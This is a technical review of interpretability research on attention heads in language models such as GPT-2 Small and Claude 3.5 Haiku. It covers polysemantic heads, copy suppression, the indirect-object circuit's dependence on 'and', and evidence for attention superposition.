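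The count of 14 heads is weak evidence by itself, because such errors could produce a similar count even if every head had exactly one role. In the earlier random samples, raters found no clear pattern in about 20% of latents. If Krzyzanowski failed to recognise the head's role in a random 20% of latents, a rough calculation suggests that all ten latents would appear to fit a single role in $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7%, of the heads, which is close to the 9.7% that he found.

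Under the same assumption, another 57% of heads, or about 82, should have one or two latents that don't fit (second row of the table), but Krzyzanowski found only 8. Misread latents alone therefore fall far short of explaining the survey results. Most heads in GPT-2 Small probably do have several roles, though the exact figure of 90% is much less certain.

Whether a head counts as polysemantic also depends on how broadly one describes a role. Each of the ten latents of head 5.10 responds to a particular context and raises the logits of words that suit it. Krzyzanowski counted the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that one could also say it has a single role, keeping track of context. The latents of head 9.0 concern what is happening to time, where someone should focus, and things done to eyes. These could easily count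 as three topics, but all ten latents were put in one group, for tracking specific concepts.

SAEs make this problem worse because they split a single behaviour, such as induction, among many latents. An annotator has to notice that these latents belong together, which is easy when they involve ten prepositions and much harder when they involve ten unrelated subjects. But a broad enough description, such as "copies information from earlier tokens", would give every head one role. Counting roles is only meaningful if there is an independent reason to treat two cases as the same, such as evidence that the head's weights handle them in the same way.

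Elhelo and Geva fixed the level of description in advance. They defined 20 relations in four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation), such as country to capital or adjective to comparative. A head counts as implementing a relation if, for at least 15% of the word pairs, the right answer is among the tokens it promotes most strongly, usually the top 10 or 25. Suppressing the right answer counts too. These were the shares of classified heads with relations from more than one category:

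| Model | Heads in more than one category |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B and 12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B and 70B | 11% |

These shares are far below 90%, but the criterion is much stricter, because a head that turns countries into both capitals and languages still has only one category. The method also ignores where heads attend, so it cannot detect induction, previous-token or context heads. When Elhelo and Geva applied the method to the heads that earlier studies had identified in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, they found further functions in every one.

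The decline with model size suggests that results from GPT-2 Small may overstate polysemanticity in larger models. In a model with more heads, each head may perform fewer functions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model is an exception, since the share is already as low as in the 70-billion model. Elhelo and Geva suspect the reason is its grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values.

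### Two tasks for head 10.2

Head 10.2, one of the polysemantic heads, was tested without SAEs. Its top latents suggested two unrelated behaviours. One is copying digits, as when a text contains "Image 2/8" and then "Image 5/" and the next token is again "8". The other is helping to complete web addresses by promoting the kinds of letters and numbers that follow "pic.twitter.com/".

Kissane and colleagues wrote artificial prompts for each behaviour. Some contained a noun and a digit, then filler text, then the same noun, so that the model had to repeat the digit. Others contained a shortened link that ended in a random identifier. The researchers set the output of each layer 10 head to zero in turn and measured how much the model's loss increased. On both sets of prompts, it increased most when they removed head 10.2.

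This confirms that 10.2 takes part in both tasks. The test used no dictionary, so the two behaviours cannot just be an artefact of how the SAE divided up the layer. Yamagiwa and colleagues also list 10.2 as a backup name-mover, which would give it a third role.

However, the test does little to support the estimate for the whole model, because 10.2 is only one of 130 heads that Krzyzanowski did not count as having a single role. The researchers tried to confirm other roles by searching web text for places where the behaviour should occur, but the results were messier. Their first descriptions were often too broad, such as succession in general for a head that continued only sequences of whole numbers. Other labels in the survey may also be too broad.

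### What the top ten latents leave out

If a tenth of a head's latents served a second role, ten latents chosen at random would miss it 35% of the time. The survey instead took the ten latents with the most concentrated decoder weights, so it could entirely miss a role whose latents are less concentrated, and the chance of this is harder to predict. Kissane and colleagues warn of this limitation. The label for head 8.5 (compound phrases such as "either A or B") is also less certain because of the poor match with DFA for that head.

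The ranking also favours latents that rely mainly on one head. This is sensible for labelling heads, but it leaves out work that several heads do together, like the "Which" latent that depended on three heads in the two-layer model. The 144 descriptions therefore do not fully describe what the 12 attention layers do.

The ten latents also don't show how much of a head's activity each role takes up. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens counts as much as one that fires constantly, so a head with nine rare latents for one task and a common one for another would appear to do mostly the first. Krzyzanowski spent only a short time on each head, and a quick look at activating texts can easily miss conditions such as absence rules.

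### The claim that head 10.7 has one main role

In 2023, McDougall and colleagues had studied a single head, 10.7, in much more depth than the survey did. They claimed that copy suppression is its "one main role across the entire training distribution". To support this, they measured how much of the head's effect this role explains, which could not be measured in the survey.

They first looked at the 5% of predictions on web text where the head had the greatest effect. These accounted for half of its total benefit to the model. In a sample of them, 80% met three conditions:

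1. Before the head acted, one of the model's ten most likely predictions was a token already in the text.
2. That earlier token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
3. It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

The head's weights fit this description for most of the vocabulary. The researchers used the OV circuit to calculate the effect of the head attending only to a given token. For 84.7% of tokens, that token was among the ten the head suppressed most. They also used the QK circuit to calculate where the head would attend if the model were about to predict a given token, and found that it would attend most to that same token 95.7% of the time.

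They then removed everything else the head does. From each source token, they kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit. They also kept only the 5% of source tokens that the model was most inclined to predict, and replaced the contributions of the others with averages. To score the result, they compared the model's predictions with and without the change:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

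Each $D$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the changed predictions are from the original ones. The $D$ in the denominator comes from replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. This calculation gave 76.9%.

When each restriction was applied separately, the one on source tokens left 95.2% of the head's effect and the one on outputs left 81.1%. So most of the unexplained effect comes from what the head writes rather than where it attends. The unexplained effect could be a second role or a less literal form of suppression, such as suppressing a closely related word. In the 1% of predictions where the head had the most influence, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect.

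This is stronger evidence for a main role than ten related latents would be, because it covers the head's total effect on ordinary text. It is consistent with the survey, which allows for some heads with a single role, and a polysemantic head can still have a dominant role. By comparison, succession explained less than half of the loss reduction from the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B.

But head 10.7 is missing from the survey's list of notable heads, although it contributes most to the suppression latents in layer 10. One explanation is that each of these latents suppresses a different word, so the ten may have seemed unrelated to someone looking for a common subject. Another is that the dictionary lacks some of the head's suppression latents. On the indirect object task, replacing the outputs of the late layers with SAE reconstructions increased the model's preference for the correct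 name. Kissane and colleagues suspected that latents for 10.7 and the other suppression head might be missing, but did not investigate.

McDougall and colleagues later stated their conclusion more cautiously. The title of their November 2024 version refers to a "motif" in attention heads, and the abstract no longer describes 10.7 as having one main role. The main text still attributes at least 76.9% of the head's role to copy suppression. Elhelo and Geva's finding of further functions also applies to the heads that suppress names in the indirect object task, including 10.7. Their method shows that the weights could produce these other effects, but not how often the effects occur in ordinary text.

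### Two heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to look at heads in a much larger model. Researchers had first studied these heads on narrow tasks. One was the early head that links the parts of split years, the parts of long words, and successive line breaks. Earlier research had covered only the line breaks, where the head measures the width of the current line. The three behaviours accounted for most of what Luger and colleagues saw on ordinary text.

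The head might process all these tokens in the same way, so the differences between them don't prove that it has different roles. To check, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs that produced the largest outputs. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the first few directions separated the years, words and line breaks into distinct clusters.

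This supports counting the roles separately better than the survey did, because it is based on the head's own activity rather than on how similar the texts seem to a reader. Luger and colleagues still treat it as a way to generate hypotheses. The directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention. A more direct test would be to build three heads that each perform one behaviour and show that together they reproduce the original head. Nobody had done this for this head when Luger and colleagues published.

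Even a clear behaviour can have limits that examples don't reveal. When the researchers tried every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They had expected it to treat all these years alike, because the tokenizer splits each one into "1" and a three-digit number.

The other head responded to dialogues between two speakers and to a function that classifies the sentiment of a text. Earlier research had found that it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, which suggested a much narrower role, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, unlike those of the early head.

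In the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, the head always copied something the model had marked as relevant to what it was about to write. When they broke down its attention scores using query-key attributions, different examples involved entirely different latents. The head still seems to handle these cases alike rather than having a separate role for each, because its key weights mapped the latent for "correct answer" close to other latents for relevant content, even though those latents were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. For the early head, the same analysis of a latent about years found only other latents about years.

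Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general role, but they are not fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and they could not describe the role precisely enough to predict what the head would do on new text, so they could not check the description against the rest of the data.

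## Interventions that test what the latents suggest

Kissane and colleagues tested two guesses that came from their latents, the first about two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 Small and the second about how the model solves the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Like the ablation of head 10.2, these experiments did not use a dictionary.

### Two induction heads in layer 5

Language models tend to have more induction heads than induction seems to require. In GPT-2 Small, heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads. They read the same residual stream and run in parallel, so neither can use the other's output.

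In the survey, head 5.1 had appeared to need a longer stretch of repeated text. Suppose a text contains the tokens ABC and later AB. At the second B, induction predicts C. The two tokens before the prediction, A and B, match the earlier text, so the prefix length is 2. If the later text is XB instead, only B matches and the prefix length is 1. Kissane and colleagues call induction long-prefix when at least two tokens match and short-prefix when only one does.

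Treating these cases differently could help a model predict the next word. Almost anything can follow "of", so the word that followed an earlier "of" is weak evidence about what comes next. If the last two or three words all match an earlier passage, the text is much more likely to be repeating itself.

The researchers first generated sequences of random tokens with repeats of different prefix lengths. They then calculated each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that induction predicts next (C in the example). Both heads scored higher with longer prefixes, but the score for 5.1 rose much more sharply, from below 0.3 with one matching token to above 0.7 with longer prefixes. Head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one matching token.

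They then found cases of long-prefix induction in the model's training text and replaced the repeated A with a different random token, so that only B still matched. Head 5.1's average induction score fell from 0.55 to 0.05. A random word in the middle of a sentence could have disrupted any head's attention, so head 5.5 serves as a control. It still scored 0.43 on the altered text.

Two further checks supported this. As the prefix got longer, head 5.1's direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token grew much larger, while head 5.5's stayed roughly constant. In a random sample of training text, head 5.1 was mostly doing long-prefix induction when it put at least 0.3 of its attention on a token other than the start-of-text marker, while head 5.5 was mostly doing short-prefix induction.

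The usual test for induction heads could not have revealed this difference. Wang and colleagues, who described the IOI circuit in 2022, ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. After the first few tokens of the second half, every match has a long prefix, so both kinds of head can score well.

Kissane and colleagues note that researchers had already found long-prefix induction in 2023 in a two-layer model without MLPs, where both of the induction heads they studied did it. The new idea suggested by the latents was that two heads in GPT-2 Small divide the work.

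The experiments also don't show how 5.1 checks the second token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* points out that a QK circuit can match on more than the preceding token, but only if the attended token carries information about the two tokens before it. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traces a case that involves this head. The text contains "in WebM" twice, and at the second "Web" a latent raises the logit of "M", mostly through 5.1. The repeated prefix, "in Web", has two tokens, as expected for this head. But the pairs of latents reported as driving the head's attention match only "Web" with "the previous token was Web". That would be enough for short-prefix induction, so something else must make 5.1 require a longer match.

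### The unexplained position signal

In IOI prompts, where the right answer is the name that appears only once, the two names can come in either order:

- ABBA: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- BABA: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

In both cases A is Mary, the correct answer, and B is John, the subject of the second clause. Researchers usually measure success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56, and GPT-2 Small gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Accuracy can be lower, because a third word may have a higher logit than both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task.

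In the 2022 circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads that detect the repetition also write information about where the first "John" was. At the last token, four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the second "John" and copy this information. Wang and colleagues call these S-inhibition heads (S for subject). The name-mover heads then use the copied information in their queries, which shifts their attention from "John" to "Mary". This is an unusual role for induction heads, because later heads use their output as a pointer to an earlier name rather than a prediction of the next token.

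Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on two signals. The token signal carries the identity of the repeated name, and the position signal carries information about where it first appeared. To separate them, they replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs recorded on altered sentences. The logit differences were as follows:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
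|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal makes the model prefer the wrong name even when the token signal is correct. The effects of the two signals are roughly additive, and the position signal's effect is more than twice as large. The researchers traced the position signal back to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering it in those heads' outputs produced at least 88% of the drop that came from altering it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name produced less than 8%.

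They could not determine what makes up the position signal, and called this one of the most interesting directions for further work. Adding text before the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56), so absolute position did not seem to matter. They expected the signal to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the name, but this test did not vary that distance.

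Others read the signal as the order of the names. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes it as an instruction to avoid the first or the second name in the sentence, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also models it as first or second. The original data could not have distinguished name order from whether a name comes before or after "and", because all 15 sentence templates that Wang and colleagues used join the names with that word.

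### Three latents that depend on "and"

Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal in layer 5, which contains induction head 5.5. They wrote the layer's output at the second "John" as a sum of latents plus the SAE's error, set one latent at a time to zero, and recorded the change in the logit difference. Because they kept the error term, the model's behaviour stayed exactly the same until they zeroed a latent.

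Hundreds of latents fired at this position on at least one of 100 prompts, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error had little effect by comparison. The same three stood out when the researchers removed latents only from the input to the S-inhibition heads' values, the route the 2022 circuit predicts.

Two of the latents matter on BABA prompts and the third on ABBA prompts. All three fire on repeated tokens in web text. The first two appear to respond when the token first appeared just before "and", and the third when it first appeared just after. Kissane and colleagues therefore proposed that the position signal depends only on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

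The latents come mainly from head 5.5, according to their decoder weights. This fits the first experiment, where the repeated name follows a different word each time, so only one token matches. The head's attention pattern alone would not have revealed the distinction, because it looks like ordinary induction in both kinds of prompt.

The known behaviour of induction heads also suggests how the BABA latents could arise. At the second "John", an induction head attends to the token after the first "John". In BABA prompts that token is "and", which the head would only have to copy. In ABBA prompts it is a word such as "went", so an earlier layer would first have to record at that position that the preceding name followed "and". Nobody has shown that GPT-2 Small does this.

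The researchers found similar latents in two other layers with the same ablation procedure, without looking for them. Layer 6 has two that respond to repeated tokens that previously came before "and", one of them specific to names. A latent in layer 3, which contains duplicate-token head 3.0, fires on repeated words whose earlier occurrence usually followed "and" or "or". One of its top excerpts contains "satellite" after an earlier "or satellite TV provider". At least some of these latents are therefore useful outside sentences about two people, and the earlier conjunction can be "or" instead of "and".

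At about the same time, Ge and colleagues found latents related to "and" using dictionaries trained on what each attention layer adds to the residual stream, after the output projection. They also noticed that the two name orders have slightly different circuits, which earlier studies had not distinguished. Because both studies found latents related to "and", these latents are less likely to be an accident of one training run or of the choice of $z_{\text{cat}}$. But Ge and colleagues did not test how changing "and" would affect the model's answers.

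### Two tests of the "and" hypothesis

For both tests, Kissane and colleagues ran the model on an ordinary IOI prompt, but replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the repeated name with outputs from a run on an altered prompt. They scored the result in the same way as loss recovered, but used the average logit difference instead of the loss. A score of 100% means the replacements work as well as the original outputs, and 0% means they work no better than zeros.

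In the first test, they made three changes to the prompt at once:

- They replaced each name with another random name, which removes the token signal.
- They added a sentence such as "It was a nice day" at the beginning, which changes the absolute positions.
- They added text between the two occurrences of the repeated name, which changes the distance between them.

The prompts had little in common except that the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", yet 93% of the logit difference remained. This is strong evidence against the explanation Wang and colleagues expected, because a signal that encoded the distance should have pointed to the wrong place.

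But the first test cannot distinguish a signal based on "and" from one based on name order, because it preserved both. A repeated name that came first, before "and", in the original prompt also did so in the altered one. The evidence for "and" therefore comes from the second test, in which the researchers changed only "and" to "alongside". The names kept their positions, so a signal based on name order should have been unaffected, but only 43.6% of the logit difference remained.

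They repeated this test with five other replacements:

| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| "plus" | 67.8% |
| "with" | 46.9% |
| "alongside" | 43.6% |
| comma | 34.5% |
| "besides" | 33.2% |
| "including" | 28.9% |

Every replacement did much more damage than the three changes in the first test combined, so the model clearly uses "and". But the position signal may not depend on that word alone, since between 29% and 68% of the logit difference survived without it.

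Several things could account for the remainder. These layers also carry the information that the name is repeated. Replacing the outputs with zeros removes that information, while changing "and" leaves it intact. The latents may also respond weakly to other words that join two names, which would fit the relatively high score for "plus". Or name order may have a smaller effect of its own.

Some of the damage may also be unrelated to position, since "When John including Mary went to the store" is ungrammatical and activations from such a sentence could disrupt later layers. A sentence with three names would separate the explanations more directly. In "Anna saw John and Mary", John is the second name but comes before "and", so the two hypotheses make opposite predictions about which kind of prompt John's signal should resemble.

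Later datasets have mostly kept the original ambiguity. *MIB* gives "When Mary and John went to the store" as its example. In sentences like this, its variable for whether a name comes first or second always matches whether the name comes before or after "and". *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) balances ABBA and BABA prompts, but its templates also join the names with "and". The older description predicts what GPT-2 Small does on these prompts just as well, but it would probably fail on sentences that join the names in another way.

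The finding also helped explain the next stage of the circuit, because the same "and" latents reappeared when Kissane and colleagues broke down a name-mover head's attention scores by pairs of latents.

### Where the dictionaries were adequate

Before relying on the layer 5 latents, the researchers checked which of their SAEs preserved the information the task needs. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its reconstruction and compared the logit difference with the original model's. They also measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which covers the whole vocabulary rather than only the two names.

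The logit difference stayed roughly the same in layers 1 to 6 and dropped noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose in layers 9 to 11, but the KL divergence there was relatively high, so the reconstructions were probably distorting the model's predictions rather than improving them.

Loss recovered on web text did not predict these results well. The layer 0 SAE had the best score but failed on this task, while the layer 1 SAE had the second-lowest score and passed. The test was easy for the layer 1 SAE, however, because Wang and colleagues' circuit contains no heads from that layer. If the task hardly uses a layer, even a rough reconstruction might leave the logit difference unchanged.

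Layers 5 and 6 do matter for the task, so passing there is more informative. The researchers also replaced several layers at once, grouped by the role of their heads in the circuit:

| Heads | Layers replaced together | Reconstruction adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2, 4 | Yes |
| Induction | 5, 6 | Yes |
| Duplicate-token | 0, 3 | No |
| S-inhibition | 7, 8 | No |
| Name-mover and copy-suppression | 9, 10, 11 | No |

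As a result, they could use latents to study the middle of the circuit but not to follow the computation from the first names to the final answer. They suspected that middle layers mostly need general latents, such as "this token is a repeat", while late layers need a separate latent for each name. Any given name is rare in web text, so an SAE has few examples for learning that name's latent.

Ge and colleagues traced individual IOI prompts from input to output. They replaced the MLPs with transcoders, held the attention patterns fixed and used attribution to find the latents that contributed to the answer. But they removed all the SAE errors before looking for a circuit, so their method cannot explain any information that the dictionaries failed to capture.

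### A comparison with supervised dictionaries

When an SAE fails on a task, the SAE may be at fault, or the activations may not split into a few meaningful directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) addressed this by building a dictionary from properties they already knew to matter, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Nanda had also supervised the work of Kissane and colleagues.

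Their supervised dictionary describes an IOI prompt by three properties: the correct name (IO), the repeated name (S) and the order in which the two names first appear (Pos). It then approximates the activation $a$ of a head on prompt $p$ as

$$a(p) \approx \bar a + u_{\text{IO}(p)} + u_{\text{S}(p)} + u_{\text{Pos}(p)}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation over all prompts. The vector for "the correct name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where this is true, minus $\bar a$. The researchers used 20,000 prompts to compute these vectors for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the heads in the circuit.

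These vectors worked well enough to serve as a standard. Replacing real activations with the supervised reconstructions preserved the model's performance on the task, and swapping one vector for another changed the corresponding property without much effect on the others. So the activations split into a few useful directions. The choice of properties mattered, though, since describing a prompt by its first, second and third name, which seems just as natural, approximated the activations poorly.

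The researchers then trained SAEs on the same activations, using a separate SAE for each head and type of vector rather than a dictionary on $z_{\text{cat}}$. They trained one group only on IOI prompts and another on OpenWebText. With the standard design, reconstructions from the SAEs trained on IOI prompts preserved most of the model's performance, but those from the SAEs trained on web text did not.

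In a harder test, the researchers tried to use the latents to edit a single property, such as making the model behave as if the correct name were Mary instead of John. They removed latents from the original activation and added latents from a prompt that differed only in that name, making at most two changes in total. An edit succeeded if the model made the same prediction as it did with the complete activation from the other prompt. They also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed, because a latent that encoded the whole prompt would pass the test without separating any properties.

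Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised vectors on this test, even when trained on IOI prompts. Gated and TopK SAEs trained on the same prompts were competitive with the supervised vectors. Standard SAEs trained on web text did worst.

The 2024 dictionaries for GPT-2 Small use both of the weaker choices, the standard design and web text, so their failures in late layers are consistent with this evaluation. The results appear less favourable for the early part of the circuit, but the evaluation tested the induction heads together with duplicate-token heads. Two of the duplicate-token heads are in layer 0, where the dictionary of Kissane and colleagues had also failed.

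A newer design alone may not solve the problem. In a smaller experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the general training text of a four-layer model that writes children's stories. The prompts said that a child loved a kind of animal and a sport, and the researchers tried to edit one of the two. Even changing eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised vectors. Much of the success of the edits with gated and TopK SAEs may therefore come from training on the task itself, which researchers cannot do when they do not yet know what they are looking for.

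For the queries of name-mover head 10.0, their SAEs split the order of the names into ten or more latents, each of which fired on a small and mostly separate set of prompts with no obvious meaning. In a toy model, splitting a two-way distinction like this across many latents could give an SAE a lower training loss than learning one latent for each side, even with unlimited data. If the layer 5 dictionary had split the "and" relation this finely, removing one latent at a time might have revealed nothing.

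A dictionary can miss information that the model uses. The queries of head 10.0 represent both the correct name and the repeated name, and removing either affects the answer. The SAEs often learned a latent for almost every correct name, but never for more than 22 of the 216 repeated names. The vectors for correct names are slightly longer than those for repeated names, and when the researchers shortened them, the SAEs learned more latents for repeated names. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

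All three sentence templates join the names with "and", so the results cannot settle whether a latent that matches the Pos property represents name order or the relation to "and".

### Backup heads and other models

Ablation can underestimate the importance of what it removes. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup name-movers took over. Ablation was therefore a demanding test for the three layer 5 latents, and removing any one of them still changed the answer's lead. Other latents may have missed the 0.2 threshold because other parts of the model compensated for their removal. The kind of attribution Ge and colleagues used avoids this problem because it removes nothing from the running model, but it does not show what the model would do without the component.

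The interventions provide evidence about what GPT-2 Small uses on particular kinds of text. They show that a trained transformer can divide induction between two heads by prefix length, and that it can locate a name by its relation to a conjunction. Finding out how common either arrangement is would require tests on many models. The two-layer model did not divide induction this way, since both of its heads did long-prefix induction. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads with the strongest direct effect on the answer did not attend to the two names at all, so even the last step of the circuit may be different in that model.

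Small changes to the sentences also matter within GPT-2 Small. Adding "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, so that both names appear twice, raised the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one from 0.7% to 23.4%. The S-inhibition heads then attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Neither the original analysis nor the tests with "and" covered this case.

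The prefix-length experiment would be easier to repeat on other models, because it needs only random tokens and attention patterns. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30, scored at least 0.3 on a test for induction heads, with some reaching 0.98. Varying the prefix length for each of these heads would show whether they also specialise or whether most are redundant.

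## Evidence that latents are spread over several heads

The "Which" latent draws on several heads. If many other latents do too, it often makes no sense to ask which head produces a given latent. Researchers have used toy models and compared dictionaries trained under different constraints, including one that ties each latent to a single head, to study how common such latents are.

### The attention-superposition hypothesis

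In attention superposition, one head takes part in several behaviours, and one behaviour is spread over several heads. Polysemantic heads such as 10.2 are evidence only for the first part, because a layer could have many of them without any two sharing a behaviour.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the idea with small one-layer transformers trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams were more frequent than chance. A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, predict C". Two rules might be "0, then 1, predicts 4" and "0, then 2, predicts 5". As in the "keep in bay" example, a single head that attends to the 0 cannot follow both rules without errors. When there were more such rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads.

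Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) partly withdrew this interpretation. The researchers had worked out a simpler model and found that two heads can follow a large number of these rules perfectly:

- The first head always attends to the current token and raises the logit that completes its rule, so 1 raises 4 and 2 raises 5.
- The second head attends to the 0 if there is one, and then writes nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output.

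The prediction remains if a 0 has appeared and cancels out otherwise. After finding this, the researchers were no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the right description. They had thought the task needed more heads than the model had because they counted each rule as a separate behaviour. A comment on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a follow-up by other researchers, argues more generally that a model that doesn't use the units you consider natural may be running an algorithm you haven't understood.

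In the two-head solution, someone who studied only the first head would wrongly conclude that the model predicts 4 after every 1. Trained models are even harder to interpret, because they divide the rules between the two heads instead of using each head for one function. *Gated Attention Blocks* describes a replacement layer, trained with a sparsity penalty on its QK circuits, that put each such rule back into one head.

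### Five behaviours in two heads

A later toy model is less open to the objection, because its behaviours are independent by construction. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Conerly described it in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). They generated five random OV matrices $W_1, \dots, W_5$, which stayed fixed. For every sample they also generated a random residual stream $X$ and five random attention patterns $A_1, \dots, A_5$. The target output was the sum of the five behaviours, passed through a ReLU:

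$$Y = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k X W_k\Big)$$

The model had to produce this output with two heads. It learned a matrix $M$ with two rows and five columns, and used it both to mix the five patterns into two and to mix the five OV matrices into two. Multiplying this out gives the model's output before the ReLU:

$$\sum_{k,\,l} (m_k \cdot m_l)\, A_k X W_l$$

Here $m_k$ is the $k$-th column of $M$, a pair of numbers giving how strongly behaviour $k$ uses each head. The five terms with $k = l$ are the intended behaviours. The other 20 are interference, in which the model attends according to one behaviour and copies according to another. The interference would vanish if the five columns were mutually perpendicular, but at most two nonzero vectors in a plane can be. If the five were spaced evenly around the unit circle, neighbouring pairs would have a dot product of 0.31 and the rest −0.81.

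Interference does little damage if it is rare. When the patterns and OV matrices are sparse, the tokens that $A_k$ selects usually contain little that $W_l$ reads, and the ReLU removes any negative result. Consistent with this, the researchers found that the columns formed a regular geometric arrangement, like those known from superposition in neurons, when the OV matrices were sparse. They tended to see no superposition when the matrices were dense.

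However, the model was given its attention patterns. The experiment shows that sharing heads can help, but not whether a transformer that has to compute its patterns from queries and keys would learn to share them.

### Binding each latent to one head

In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for the same effect in a real 18-layer language model. They asked readers to treat the results as a colleague's preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. Their main tool was the multi-token transcoder, which predicts an attention layer's output from its input in three steps:

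1. An encoder, much like an SAE's, computes each latent's activation $a_i$ at every source token.
2. Each latent moves its activations to later tokens with its own attention pattern, a learned weighted sum of the original heads' patterns. The weights $\ell_i^h$ form the latent's head loading vector.
3. A decoder vector $d_i$ writes the result at the destination.

Leaving out constant terms, the predicted output at token $t$ is

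$$\hat y_t = \sum_i d_i \sum_{s \le t} \Big(\sum_h \ell_i^h A_{ts}^h\Big)\, a_i(x_s)$$

An attention-output SAE is active only at the destination, so researchers have to use DFA to trace where its information came from. A multi-token transcoder has activations at both the source and the destination. It also has a fixed loading for each head, whereas the heads' contributions to an SAE latent vary from prompt to prompt. However, it has to train on whole contexts, while an SAE can train on one token's activations at a time.

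The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 latents. Many of the latents had clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. The loadings can be negative, and a common type of latent attends positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. The researchers didn't know what this type was for.

The researchers tested for attention superposition by training a second version that could use only the largest entry of each head loading vector. It usually needed two to four times the L0 to reach the same error as the original. Its latents also looked worse and were much more likely to attend between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers took these results as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

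Some loss was inevitable, because the full version can do everything the restricted one can. The size of the gap can be explained without superposition. Suppose two heads attend to the same word and copy the same information from it, in different proportions on different texts. The full version can cover both heads with one latent, but the restricted version needs two. The same would happen if the model had two exact copies of one head. A factor of two to four therefore suggests that several heads often move the same information at once. It doesn't establish that the layer has more behaviours than heads, or that any head's share would be misleading by itself. Choosing a single head for each latent may also make training harder, which would account for some of the gap.

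The head loadings also helped the researchers identify families of latents, which attention-output SAEs do not label. The transcoders' induction latents relied mainly on known induction heads and formed tight clusters, often with nearly identical loadings. Other clusters concerned a token's position in its clause and, apparently, the prediction of delimiters. Cluster sizes varied smoothly, whereas the researchers had expected many small clusters for narrow rules and a few large ones for broad copying. There may therefore be no sharp boundary between the two.

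They also tested whether a dictionary benefits from jointly learning what moves and how it moves. They trained an ordinary SAE on the layer's input and a single-head transcoder decoder on top of it, without letting the decoder influence which latents the SAE learned. This did somewhat better than joint training at very low L0 and high error, and similarly or much worse elsewhere. The latents were also harder to interpret. Training a dictionary without regard to attention thus seems to produce latents that are less suitable for describing it.

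### Value vectors from two layers

If behaviours can extend over several heads within a layer, they might also extend over several layers. Jermyn and colleagues tested this by training three SAEs on concatenated value vectors: one on all heads in layer 4, one on all heads in layer 10, and one on both layers together. These layers contained the model's clearest induction heads.

Jermyn and colleagues compared the joint SAE with the two single-layer SAEs by adding the single-layer L0s and combining their errors. The joint SAE needed roughly half the L0 to reach the same normalised error. They regard this as significant evidence that attention uses representations that cross layers.

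This result also has a simpler reading. Heads compute their values from the residual stream, which at layer 10 still contains much of what it contained at layer 4. If a token's vector includes "this is a surname" at both layers, heads in both can read it. The joint SAE then needs one latent where the separate SAEs need two, which would halve the L0 exactly. Value vectors contain no attention weights, so the experiment cannot show whether the two layers move the surname information to the same places.

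The way the researchers combined the errors may also have favoured the joint SAE. They describe summing the two normalised errors and dividing by the square root of two. Taken literally, this turns two errors of 0.2 into 0.28, while a joint SAE that was equally good on each layer would score 0.2. The problem disappears if they actually summed the squared errors.

### Thousands of small heads

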